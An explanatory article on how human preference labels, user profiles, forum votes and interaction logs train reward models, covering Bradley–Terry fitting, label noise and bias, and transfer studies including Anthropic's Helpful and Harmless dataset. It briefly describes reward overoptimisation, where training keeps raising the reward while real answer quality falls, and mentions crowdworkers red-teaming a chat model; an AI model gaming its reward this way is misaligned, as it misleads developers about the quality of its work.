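# Human preference labels, user profiles and interaction logs as training data for reward models

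## How preference data become a reward, and how they can mislead it

A reward model gives an answer a score meant to predict how much people would prefer it. AI developers use the scores to train chatbots, to pick the best of several drafts and to filter training data. They train reward models on records of human preference, including the choices of paid annotators, votes by website visitors, facts about individual users, thumbs-up clicks and whole conversations. Developers use these records when no rule or program can check an answer, for instance to judge which of two poems is better or which explanation is clearer.

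Language models now supply many preference labels. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, revised November 2026), Lambert reports that academic researchers find these labels about as good as human ones. The leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

### From comparisons to a trained model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts from a language model that can already follow instructions, and it has three steps.

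1. Developers collect comparisons. An annotator reads a prompt and two candidate responses and picks one, which gives a preference pair.
2. They fit a reward model to the pairs. This is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number.
3. They train the original model against the reward. It writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

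The link between choices and scores in the second step is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) is the score of answer A, and σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2.20 gives 90%. Training then looks for the scores with the lowest average loss over all the pairs, where the loss on one pair is

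loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

With a gap of 2.20 in favour of A, a label for A costs 0.11 and a label for B costs 2.30. If 90 labels in 100 go to A, the average loss is lowest at exactly the gap where σ equals 0.90. So for a pair taken on its own, the fitted gap is just the logarithm of the odds in the votes, ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20. (Real datasets have one or a few labels per pair, and the model has to generalise from similar answers.)

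In the third step, the developer maximises the average reward minus a penalty, which is β times a measure of how far the new model differs from the old one. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) gives the optimal solution, which multiplies the old probability of each answer by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, and rescales the results to sum to 1. A small β therefore turns modest differences in reward into large changes in behaviour. The penalty is needed because the reward only approximates what people want. If training pushes too hard, the reward keeps rising while the real quality of the answers peaks and then falls.

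Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the preference pairs. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the model as it was before DPO training. It uses the same Bradley–Terry formula, so errors in the pairs affect it too.

### What one score leaves out

The formula uses only the differences between scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that adding a constant to the score of every answer to a prompt does not change any predicted choice. Comparisons alone therefore cannot show whether two answers are both good or both bad. Lambert points out that, in practice, the preferred answer is often still wrong, only less so than the other.

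Reducing a choice to one number also discards the reasons for it. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert lists the factors that number has to combine, including helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste, as well as the annotator's psychology and culture and the interface on the screen.

How strongly users prefer one answer to another is hard to recover from their choices. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives a numerical example. Nine users in ten slightly prefer the second of two answers (1 against 0.5 for the first), while the tenth finds the second offensive (−10 against 0.5). Under the Bradley–Terry formula, about 56% of the pooled choices go to the second answer, although its average score is 0.6 lower.

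Preference labels also depend on who gives them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is not an input to the reward model. They imagine a chatbot for college applicants whose customers are mostly well off. Most of these customers would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This slightly benefits the majority but greatly harms the students who depend on the grant.

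The same paper proves that fitting a reward to pooled labels ranks answers by Borda count, given unlimited data and a score that can be set independently for each answer. Borda count is a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of beating the others on offer, so the ranking depends on which candidate answers are included. In another example from *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, two equal groups split almost evenly between two answers, and adding a third answer that is nobody's favourite reverses the order of the first two.

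Actual reward models cannot score every answer independently, which can make matters worse. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, review a proof that a simple linear reward model can rank one answer above another that every annotator prefers. The proof does not show that such cases are common. They also point out that majority preferences can form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, which no set of scores can represent.

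### Labels, profiles and logs

The records behind a reward come in three kinds, which differ in how much the person knew about giving a judgement.

| Kind of data | Who supplies it | What the person sees | What the record holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Annotators, usually for pay, or visitors who vote on a website | A prompt, two or more candidate responses, often written instructions | A choice, a ranking or a rating |
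| User profiles | The user, by answering a survey or through earlier behaviour | A questionnaire, or only the ordinary product | Demographics, stated wishes, past choices or history |
| Interaction logs | Users of a product, while they are busy with something else | Usually a single answer, sometimes with feedback buttons | Messages, clicks, reactions, time on the page |

The interface shapes preference labels, even though they look like the most direct evidence. Some interfaces allow ties, while others force a choice. Some ask how strongly people prefer an answer, on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers then mostly reduce the ratings to a winner and a loser. Labels are also not always distinct from interaction logs, since ChatGPT has shown ordinary users two answers side by side and asked which they preferred. In the example that Lambert reproduces, the two answers are so close in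 content that the choice can hardly carry much information.

A user profile identifies whose judgement the reward model should predict, but it doesn't contain that user's judgement of the answer being scored. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) builds on a design in which the model computes several shared scores, for qualities such as concision or formality, and weights them differently for each user. The weights come from a handful of that user's past choices.

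Anyone using interaction logs has to decide what the user's behaviour meant. A thumbs-down is at least a deliberate judgment. Closing the tab or asking the same question again is implicit feedback, which is behaviour interpreted as a sign of satisfaction or dissatisfaction when the user wasn't asked for a judgment. A user may close the tab because the answer was useless or because it was all they needed.

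### Noise, bias and heterogeneity

Two labels for the same pair may disagree because of label noise, which is random error that would come out differently on another try, or label bias, which is error in a consistent direction, such as towards longer answers. They may also disagree without any error because of preference heterogeneity, meaning real and stable differences between people. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *Position*, distinguish error from difference by cause. Carelessness, misread instructions and faulty interfaces produce errors, which better training and design can reduce. Real ambiguity and subjectivity produce variation that no guideline can remove and, in their view, none should.

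Noise is the easiest to reason about. Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B 90% of the time, and a fault then flips 20% of the labels at random. The share of labels for A becomes

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

and the fitted score gap falls from 2.20 to ln(0.74/0.26) = 1.05. The reward model is now much less sure of itself, but A still comes out ahead. For this pair the damage is almost the same as halving the score difference, which turns 90% into 75%, as *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) works out. The resemblance ends with lopsided pairs. Under 20% flips even a unanimous preference shows up as 80%, so no fitted gap can exceed 1.39, and the clearest preferences lose the most.

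A developer who knows the flip rate can correct for flipped labels on average. In this example, (0.74 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.40) recovers the original 0.90. At a flip rate of 50%, the denominator is zero and the labels carry no information about the true preference. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) builds such a correction into the training loss and, because nobody knows the flip rate in practice, proposes tuning it on held-out data. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts most real annotation noise between 5% and 20%, so the example's 20% is at the top of that range.

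More labels also help. A single label favors the less popular answer 26% of the time in the noisy set and 10% of the time in the clean one. The majority of five independent noisy labels favors it about 11% of the time, making it roughly as reliable as one clean label. Large simulations in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) are consistent with this. Bradley–Terry noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels, but the scaling trend from the noiseless runs persisted with a slightly looser fit. The paper hypothesizes that additional comparisons are needed to average out the noise.

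Collecting more labels does not remove a bias that annotators share. If the shorter of two answers deserves a score 0.5 higher, but annotators' bias toward length adds a full point to the longer one, the longer answer leads by 0.5 and wins 62% of the labels. A million more labels would only make the estimate of that 62% more precise.

*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compared the two kinds of error by training a small language model, Pythia-2.8B, with DPO on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, a public collection of preference pairs. It measured how often the trained model's implied reward ranked a pair correctly, where guessing gives 50%.

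| Labels flipped | Flips at random | Flips dependent on answer length |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3% | 63.3% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 51.7% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 54.3% |
| 40% | 57.0% | 52.0% |

Randomly flipping a fifth of the labels barely reduced accuracy. Flips that followed length removed most of what the model had learned, even at 10%. The figures vary by a point or two (20% looks better than 10% in both columns), and the starting accuracy of 63.3% is not high, but the difference between the columns is far larger than this variation. Dr.DPO, a variant meant to withstand noisy labels, did better than plain DPO under random flips but fell to 44.9%, worse than guessing, when 40% of the flips followed length.

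Heterogeneity can leave no trace at all in the pooled numbers. Suppose 60% of people choose a formal answer over a casual one with probability 0.9, and the other 40% choose it with probability 0.1. The pooled share for the formal answer is

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58

and the fitted gap is ln(0.58/0.42) = 0.32. A population in which everyone was mildly in favour, each person choosing the formal answer 58% of the time, would give exactly the same labels and exactly the same reward. Yet in the divided population nobody is mildly in favour. The individual gaps are +2.20 and −2.20.

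The third step of RLHF can magnify even a small gap like 0.32. With β at 0.1, it multiplies the odds of the formal answer over the casual one by about 25. A model that was equally likely to give either answer would then write formally 96% of the time for everyone, including the 40% who reject that style nine times in ten.

A developer cannot tell the two populations apart from one anonymous either-or label per person, however many people answer. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves this in general and adds that such labels also cannot rule out that people had no preference and the form made them pick one. The developer can tell the populations apart by asking each annotator the same question twice. The paper shows that the rate at which two different people disagree, minus the rate at which one person disagrees with themselves, depends only on stable differences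 between people. In the divided population, two people disagree 49% of the time, but one person contradicts their own earlier choice only 18% of the time. In the mildly favourable population, both figures are 49%. To detect when people have no preference, the developer can add a "no preference" button.

The proof assumes that a person's second answer is independent of the first, given their taste. An annotator who remembers the first answer would violate this assumption. The proof also assumes that each annotator has a fixed tendency that can be measured, which is open to doubt, and the paper's experiments use synthetic data. A bigger obstacle is that the necessary data seldom exist. According to Xu and colleagues, the major public preference datasets either have one annotator per item or merge several labels into one.

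Noise, bias and heterogeneity need different remedies, so it matters which one is present. More labels average out noise, bias requires changing how the labels are collected or corrected, and heterogeneity requires either user profiles or an explicit decision about whose preference should count. A developer who mistakes the divided population for a noisy one will buy more labels, which will only make the 58% estimate more precise.

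### What to ask of a preference dataset

The first question about any of these records is what the label measured. Someone may click on the formal answer because they like formality, are following the annotation guidelines, tend to favor longer answers, or have no better option. Lambert lists as an open question whether professional annotators follow their instructions or their own values.

Another question is whether the learned reward holds for another task, product or population. Halpern and colleagues note that a reward model must generalise from the answers people judged to new answers, from the prompts in the dataset to new prompts, and from the sampled annotators to a wider public. Careful annotators may want something different from a product's users, so good labels do not guarantee that the reward will transfer. A reward learned from noisy labels may still transfer, because a good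 deal of random error can leave the order of the answers unchanged. The direct test is to fit a reward to one set of judgements and check its predictions against judgements collected elsewhere.

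## Labels on Reddit summaries and votes on Stack Exchange: two tests of transfer

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) wanted a model that could summarise Reddit posts, but they had no good automatic measure of a summary's quality. The standard score, ROUGE, counts the words a summary shares with a human-written one, and it matches people's judgement poorly. So in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, they collected 64,832 human comparisons and trained a reward model on them.

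In an earlier project, labellers had liked summaries that copied sentences from the text, but the researchers thought the results were poor. The new team hired labellers through the freelancing platform Upwork and two labelling firms, Scale and Lionbridge. It gave them detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and kept checking their choices against its own. The main criterion was how faithfully a summary conveyed the post to someone who could read only the summary. Labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The labels therefore reflect the researchers' idea of a good summary about as well as the researchers' own labels would have, but they don't show whether Reddit's users shared that idea.

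People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the ones the posters had written 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries. Some of the advantage came from the trained models writing longer summaries. Correcting for length lowered the score of a trained model with 6.7 billion parameters by about 5 points, to about 65%.

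The team then gave its models news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, without collecting any comparisons of news summaries for training. The 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries nearly matched the human-written reference summaries and, according to OpenAI's blog post *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, beat them once length was held equal. The reference summaries were a low bar, since the same labellers also preferred an article's first three sentences to its reference summary. Still, the model was pretrained on plenty of news but never trained on judgements of news summaries, so whatever it had learned about which news summaries people prefer came from Reddit.

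### Three moves to a new domain

Six years later, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, took up the same Reddit comparisons with newer models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. They tested three moves from a source domain, which has preference labels, to a target domain, which has none:

- from summaries of Reddit posts to summaries of news articles;
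- from answers on Reddit's AskEngineers forum to answers on AskCulinary, its cooking counterpart;
- from refusing requests about cybercrime to refusing requests about violence and physical harm.

They compared five ways of using the labels. DPO learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, while KTO learns from single answers marked desirable or undesirable. ORPO trains the model in a single stage both to imitate the preferred answer and to favor it over the rejected one. PPO and GRPO are reinforcement learning algorithms that train against a separate reward model. GRPO scores each answer relative to others that the model being trained has just written for the same prompt.

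For summaries and forum answers, the language model GPT-5-nano chose between the trained model's output and a human-written reference. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which it chose the trained model's output. For safety, an OpenAI moderation tool flagged unsafe answers. The study therefore mostly measures trained models and provides little direct evidence about the accuracy of reward models. DPO, KTO and ORPO don't have a separate reward model, and PPO can produce a poor model even when its reward model is good.

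These are Llama's win rates on summaries:

| Training | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 45.0% | 16.0% |
| Imitation of Reddit summaries | 59.6% | 36.1% |
| The same, then DPO on Reddit preferences | 89.9% | 58.1% |
| The same, then PPO on Reddit preferences | 44.3% | 59.7% |
| The same, then GRPO on Reddit preferences | 62.6% | 58.8% |
| Imitation of AI-written news summaries | 95.7% | 83.4% |
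| The same, then DPO on AI-made news pairs | 95.8% | 78.5% |

On news, which is what a developer moving to news would care about, DPO, PPO and GRPO all score between 58% and 60%. Karouzos and colleagues put a lot of weight on the gap between the Reddit and news columns, which is 31.8 points for DPO and 3.8 for GRPO, and they conclude that DPO specialises too much in its source. But DPO has the larger gap because it gained so much more on Reddit. Compared with imitation alone, it added 30 points on Reddit and 22 on news, so most of the benefit transferred.

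Oddly, PPO made the model worse at summarizing Reddit posts, the task it was trained on, and better at summarizing news. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this partly to PPO's known instability, which they say made the model forget some of what it had learned about Reddit. KTO's results resembled DPO's but were weaker (81.1% on Reddit, 51.1% on news), and ORPO barely improved on imitation on either task.

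Some of the remaining shortfall on news had little to do with preferences. Llama's news score rose to 65.6% when it was trained to imitate first news summaries and then Reddit summaries, before DPO on the Reddit preferences. The news summaries carried no preference labels and only showed the model what a news summary looks like.

In the cooking test, the gap was close to zero for nearly every method, but the raw scores are less encouraging. DPO on engineering preferences raised Llama's score on engineering questions from 54.6% to 60.7%, but its score on cooking questions stayed at about 61.4%. The judge may also have been too lenient. Asked why cooks put vegetables under a roasting turkey, the DPO model explained that they soak up fat, which would otherwise smoke or start a fire, whereas the untrained model had talked about gravy. When Karouzos and colleagues instructed the judge to look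 for a professional culinary manner and mark down engineering jargon, the DPO model's score fell from 61.5% to 57.6%. That instruction was their own guess at what cooks want, so the significance of the drop depends on whether the guess is right.

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that refusal of cybercrime requests does not transfer to violence. The figures do not seem to support that, because the models had hardly learned to refuse cybercrime requests. Training Llama with GRPO on cybercrime labels raised its share of safe answers from 38.4% to 43.9% on cybercrime prompts and from 32.9% to 39.5% on violence prompts, so the small gain carried over in full. Where a method did learn to refuse, the refusals also carried over. KTO applied directly to OLMo raised its safety score from 35.9% to 74.5% on cybercrime and from 48.2% to 76.5% on violence. Some methods may have learned so little from the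 labels because they record only which of two answers was safer, and both may have been unsafe.

### Labels made by another model

The highest news score, 83.37%, came from Llama trained on synthetic data for the target domain. A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, wrote three summaries of each news article. Karouzos and colleagues labeled each of these as preferred and the original human summary as rejected without anyone comparing them, so the label depends only on who wrote the summary. The model that scored 83.37% was trained to imitate the larger model's summaries, without using the rejected ones. Adding DPO on the pairs lowered the score to 78.5%.

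The judge, GPT-5-nano, is a further reason for caution. On 200 of the news pairs, it preferred the larger model's summary to the human one 96.5% of the time. The smaller model learned to write like the larger one and was then scored by the same judge, so its score partly measures how well it copied a style the judge already preferred. Karouzos and colleagues compared the judge with people only on the engineering and cooking answers, where it agreed with individual annotators 62–80% of the time and annotators agreed with each other 69–77% of the time.

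The gain came more from using news examples than from the larger model's skill. When the larger model wrote summaries of Reddit posts instead, imitation gave a news score of only 44.2%, and DPO gave 62.9%. A tenth of the AI-written news summaries was enough to reach 83.7%.

The summaries also became less varied. Karouzos and colleagues had each model summarise each of 500 articles 16 times and measured how much the 16 versions differed in meaning, on a scale where 0 means no difference. Llama scored 0.46 after imitating Reddit summaries, 0.24 after DPO on Reddit preferences, and 0.07 or 0.08 after imitation, DPO, KTO or ORPO on the AI-made data. PPO and GRPO kept more variety, at 0.22 and 0.25. Less variety is not obviously bad in a summary, since the article doesn't change between attempts. A clearer fault is that the model began to fit unrelated articles to one template, starting with "The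 article discusses". The template appeared in about 10% of its summaries, close to the larger model's rate, and in about 0.2% of the human ones, and the judge did not give lower scores for it.

### Reward models tested on other people's labels

A more direct test leaves out the chatbot and measures how often a reward model picks the answer that people preferred in a dataset it wasn't trained on. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports this test on three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. The helpfulness datasets are Anthropic's, with human choices between two answers; HelpSteer3, with graded choices from several annotators; and UltraFeedback, with ratings from GPT-4. The table shows the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B reward models trained on each dataset's original labels. Guessing would give 50%.

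| Trained on | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | 72.6% | 67.8% | 71.5% |
| HelpSteer3 | 61.0% | 79.3% | 73.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 64.7% | 71.3% | 77.3% |

Every model beat guessing on every dataset, and the model trained on a dataset's own labels always did best on it. The others scored 4 to 12 points lower.

Across all six datasets and two model families, the average loss from training on another dataset was 5.2 points. The loss averaged 8.4 points for helpfulness and only 2.0 for harmlessness. In one case, training on other datasets gave better results. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the dataset behind the cybercrime test above, a Llama reward model trained on its own labels scored 89.3%, while models trained on the other two harmlessness datasets scored 92.6% and 96.5%. People seem to agree more about which answer is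 harmful than about which is helpful, at least in these datasets.

The study mainly tested what happens when a small model supplies the labels for a larger one. The small model first learned from half of a dataset's original labels and then relabelled the other half. Training the larger model on these new labels instead of the originals lowered its scores on unfamiliar datasets by another 1.15 points, far less than the drop caused by the change of dataset itself. A method called ANCHOR, which penalises the reward model for moving its internal representations too far from those it had after pretraining, reduced the extra drop to 0.23 points. Even with ANCHOR, a Qwen model trained on the small model's labels for HelpSteer3 got only 56.8% of Anthropic's helpfulness pairs right, compared with 59.4% for the small model itself.

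The cause of the 5.2 points is hard to identify because, as Le and colleagues point out, the datasets differ in their prompts, answers and annotation rules all at once. Prompts average 162 tokens (words or pieces of words) in Anthropic's helpfulness data and 565 in HelpSteer3, and preferred answers average 56 and 389 tokens, respectively. A reward model trained on one dataset may do badly on another because the text is unfamiliar or because the annotators had different preferences.

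The distinction matters because there is a remedy for unfamiliar text. Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, train a reward model on labelled source data and unlabelled target data together. One part of the model learns to predict the source preferences. Another, the critic, learns to tell the two domains apart, while the underlying language model learns representations that make this difficult. The hope is that the features which survive are the ones common to both. They prove a bound for the method, which they call DIAL:

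target error ≤ source error + (K/2) × W

Here W is the distance between the source and target texts, and K limits how sharply the reward can change from one text to a similar one. The proof assumes that both domains share a single true reward, so the bound does not apply if users in the target domain want something different from users in the source domain.

In the experiments, DIAL did much better when the true reward stayed the same than when the judgement itself changed. In one test, Wu and Choudhury machine-translated Reddit questions and answers into Korean, Thai and Chinese and kept the original preferences, so the true reward did not change. DIAL raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 66.1%. On Korean legal advice it reached 68%, close to the 69% of a model trained on the Korean labels. In another test, a reward model trained on ratings of short argument fragments had a rank correlation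 of 0.51 with ratings of whole student essays. DIAL raised this to 0.56, no better than two simpler methods, while training on essay ratings gave 0.86.

The transfer results, from Reddit to news and from one dataset to another, make sense if the labels mix a broad standard with local ones. A summary should give the main points and an answer should address the question wherever the text comes from, and this part of the preference carried over, even from casual posts to journalism. Reward models had to relearn local preferences, such as how long an answer should be or whether a cook wants to hear about gravy or burning fat.

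### Votes from public forums

Forum users cast a great many votes, without instructions, pay or a researcher present. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) turned these votes into preference pairs in *WorldPM*, a project of Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University. They scored each answer on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, as its upvotes minus its downvotes, plus one if the asker had accepted it. They then paired answers to the same question that had different scores and labelled the higher-scoring one as preferred. Most questions have only one answer, so they produce no pairs.

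Reward models trained on pairs of answers 1 or 2 votes apart did about as well as those trained on pairs at least 11 votes apart, which suggests that narrow margins are not mostly noise. An early answer has longer to collect votes, so a wide margin may partly reflect when the answers were posted.

To choose a source, Wang and colleagues trained a separate 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums. They tested the models on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between two chatbots' answers; on questions with checkable answers; and on three mixed collections of tests, RMB, RewardBench and RM-Bench. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

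| Tested on | Stack Exchange | Its mathematics board only | Reddit | Quora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena votes | 62.8 | 62.9 | 55.1 | 60.2 |
| Checkable answers | 62.1 | 62.0 | 59.4 | 57.7 |
| RMB | 76.7 | 75.0 | 59.5 | 66.1 |
| RewardBench | 84.4 | 83.3 | 77.0 | 69.0 |
| RM-Bench | 72.5 | 75.0 | 60.7 | 60.9 |

The reward model trained on Stack Exchange votes scored higher than those trained on Reddit and Quora data on every test. It also beat ArmoRM, an existing open reward model, on RMB and on the Chatbot Arena votes (62.8% against 60.2%), although Stack Exchange users were not voting on chatbots.

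The mathematics column is the most surprising, because votes on mathematical answers alone predicted general preferences about as well as votes from the whole network. Votes from the programming board, Stack Overflow, did equally well. Wang and colleagues infer that human preferences do not depend on the domain. That goes too far, because the mathematics and programming boards share a website, its moderation and its customs, so voting habits largely stayed the same when the topic changed. When the community changed as well, as with Reddit and Quora, the results were clearly worse. A safer reading is that the subject of the questions matters less than how a community votes on the answers.

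The ranking of the forums changed when Wang and colleagues used an existing reward model, Qwen-2.5-72B-RM, to remove every pair for which its scores contradicted the votes. The RewardBench score of the model trained on Quora rose from 69.0% to 85.4%, and its other scores roughly matched those of the model trained on Stack Exchange, which gained little from the filter. So the Quora data did contain useful preferences, mixed with votes that conflicted with them.

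Wang and colleagues then trained a reward model on the discarded Stack Exchange pairs. It scored about 20% on RewardBench, so reversing every choice would give about 80%. They take this as a sign that the discarded votes were real preferences in the opposite direction, and they argue against treating such votes as noise. But the experiment can't distinguish real preferences from random errors. If some votes were random errors, a filter that keeps only the pairs whose votes contradict a good reward model would collect those errors, and training on them would also produce a reversed reward model.

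### Where more votes stopped helping

For the main experiment, Wang and colleagues gathered about 15 million pairs from Stack Exchange and trained models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on them, using each pair once. They measured the loss on three kinds of test as the training data grew.

On adversarial tests, the rejected answer looks good but contains an inserted error, goes off topic or leaves something out. The loss on these tests fell steadily with more data for every size of model. On the six objective tests, which cover subjects such as mathematics, code and science, one answer is correct and the other is wrong. The smallest model improved on none of them, the 7-billion-parameter model improved on two and got worse on some of the harder ones, and the 72-billion-parameter model improved on all six. On subjective tests, where the label is a person's preference, more data brought no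 steady improvement at any size.

The first two results have a fairly simple explanation. Wrong answers on Stack Exchange tend to lose votes whoever is voting, so every extra million pairs adds examples of the same standard. A model must recognise the mistakes to learn from these examples, which is presumably why the hard objective tests needed the largest model. In a subjective test, the right choice depends on the people who supplied the labels, and a model learns little about them from more Stack Exchange votes.

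Wang and colleagues favour style as a more specific explanation. Early in training, their models relied heavily on length: they were right on 82% of the pairs in which voters had preferred the longer answer, but on only 57% of those in which voters had preferred the shorter one. Later training slowly raised the second figure without lowering the first. If the people whose preferences a subjective test measures like long, heavily formatted answers, a model that is becoming less reliant on length will score worse on that test even as its judgement of content improves.

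To check this, they added four style measures to the model's score difference: length and the numbers of lists, headings and bold passages. They then fitted weights to these to best predict the test labels. This changed the results considerably for Chatbot Arena votes and GPT-4 labels, and the effect grew with training, as expected under this explanation. On Chatbot Arena, the 72-billion-parameter model now did better than the 7-billion-parameter one.

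Another experiment supports this. The reward models chose the best of 256 answers from a chatbot, and an AI judge compared the chosen answers with those of other models. The 72-billion-parameter model's choices kept improving until about 10 million training pairs when the judge was told to value concision, but peaked at 0.6 million when the judge was asked only for the best output from a human perspective.

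Style still cannot be the whole explanation. On the third subjective test, HelpSteer2, which trained annotators labeled, correcting for style made almost no difference, yet more training data did not help there either. Even on the other two tests, correcting for style did not produce steady gains from more data, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge as an open question.

Some of the flatness could come from the loss function, which penalizes high confidence when people disagree. If 65% of voters prefer answer A, the average loss is lowest, at 0.65, when the model scores A 0.62 higher than the other answer. If the model widens that gap to 2, the loss rises to 0.83, although the ranking is still correct. But the style comparison rescaled the scores before computing the loss, which should remove much of this effect, and the improvement still did not appear. The remaining possibility is that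 voters differ in tastes other than style, such as tone or culture, which Wang and colleagues did not measure.

The votes were useful for subjective tests even though the line is flat. With 800,000 pairs, the Stack Exchange model already scored higher than ArmoRM on Chatbot Arena. It learned what it could about subjective preferences early, and the next 14 million pairs added little.

Forum votes were most useful as a first stage before training on ordinary preference labels. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned 72-billion-parameter models on about 7,000 comparisons from HelpSteer2, with and without the forum stage. With style held equal, the forum stage raised accuracy on code from 60.8% to 69.3%, but accuracy on Chatbot Arena votes rose only from 64.8% to 66.7%. With 800,000 ordinary comparisons instead of 7,000, both gains shrank to about one percentage point. The forum stage mostly improved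 the models' ability to tell a sound answer from a faulty one, and it helps most when a developer has few labels. To predict which of two sound answers people would prefer, the models still needed labels from those people.

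## Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset: crowd labels for two broad words

For an early chat assistant, Anthropic gave labellers less detailed instructions than OpenAI gave its summary labellers, but more guidance than forum users, who vote with none. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) paid crowdworkers to pick the more helpful or the more harmful of two answers, and mostly let them decide what those words meant. Anthropic published about 160,000 of these preference pairs. By the time Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) published *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, an outside audit of the dataset, other developers had used it to train more than 200 models.

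### How Anthropic collected the pairs

Workers chatted with a language model. At each turn they picked one of two replies, and the conversation continued from there. In the helpfulness task they asked for help with anything that could be done in text, and picked the more helpful and honest reply. In the harmlessness task they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour, which is known as red-teaming, and picked the more harmful reply, so the dataset lists the other reply as the preferred one. Workers also marked how strong their preference was. Bai and colleagues dropped the pairs with the weakest preferences and gave the rest equal weight.

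Anthropic gave workers fairly specific instructions on helpfulness. It asked for the kind of help a friend or an expert would give, and told workers not to reward invented facts, made-up web addresses, idle chatter or approval of illegal acts. It gave much less guidance for the harmlessness task, telling workers to make the assistant say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful" things. Partway through the project, Anthropic suggested to its regular workers that they count factual errors as harmful. The less regular workers, who mostly did red-teaming, did not receive this suggestion, so some workers probably counted more things as harmful than others did.

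Anthropic recruited workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and accepted only those in the US with the site's "Masters" qualification. Spot checks had suggested that the general and international pools did worse work, but nobody studied this systematically. About 20 people produced roughly 80% of the data. The researchers read these workers' conversations and kept the people whose conversations were varied and sophisticated, on the theory that good writers would also be good judges. The workers they kept and freelancers from Upwork formed a regular group of about 30.

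In an anonymous survey of the regular group, 19 of the 28 respondents were white and one was Black. Twenty had a degree, and none was over 54. Among 115 other workers, 94 were white and 10 were Black.

The two halves of the dataset differ in which models wrote the answers:

| Source of the answers | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| The first model, before any training on preferences | 44,000 | 42,000 |
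| The best of several drafts, picked by an early reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Models trained with RLHF and updated about once a week | 22,000 | none |

Nearly all the harmlessness pairs compare two replies from the weakest model in the project. The conversations also tended to get worse as they went on, because each one continued from the more harmful reply. Bai and colleagues chose this design to suit other research on harmful behaviour. They thought it a poor way to teach good behaviour, and advised others to let workers pick the better reply instead. For the models in *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic kept human labels for helpfulness but switched to AI feedback for harmlessness.

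### Low agreement and the case for broad instructions

Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on about 63% of roughly 320 pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and OpenAI's summary labellers had agreed with their researchers 77% of the time. If both groups had the same standard and made independent errors at the same rate, 63% agreement would mean that each was right about 75.5% of the time (0.755² + 0.245² = 0.63). But they may have had different standards, and the agreement rate alone doesn't show which explanation is right. With 320 pairs, the margin of error is about 5 points either way, and Bai and colleagues suspected that these pairs were harder than average.

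Anthropic's researchers deliberately did not select workers for agreement. They said they wanted to test a training method, not prescribe what "helpful" and "harmless" mean, so workers could interpret the words "as they see fit". They hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be worth as much as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. They also avoided filtering by agreement because it would have penalised some of the most useful contributors. When workers reviewed one another's conversations, those who raised difficult topics got lower agreement scores, because choosing between two replies is harder on a difficult topic.

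Some evidence supports this defence. The largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did, as one would expect if many noisy labels average out to something better than a single label. On separate comparisons that Anthropic wrote to test helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the reward model chose the intended answer 86% of the time. Google researchers had reported a mean human score of 75% on the same test.

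Averaging cannot remove a weakness that the workers share, though, and they seem to have shared a weakness in judging honesty. They often preferred replies with broken links, despite the warnings in the instructions. The reward model's most confident mistakes on Anthropic's test were similar. In the worst case, it scored a fluent but partly wrong account of US presidential elections much higher than a reply that admitted not knowing.

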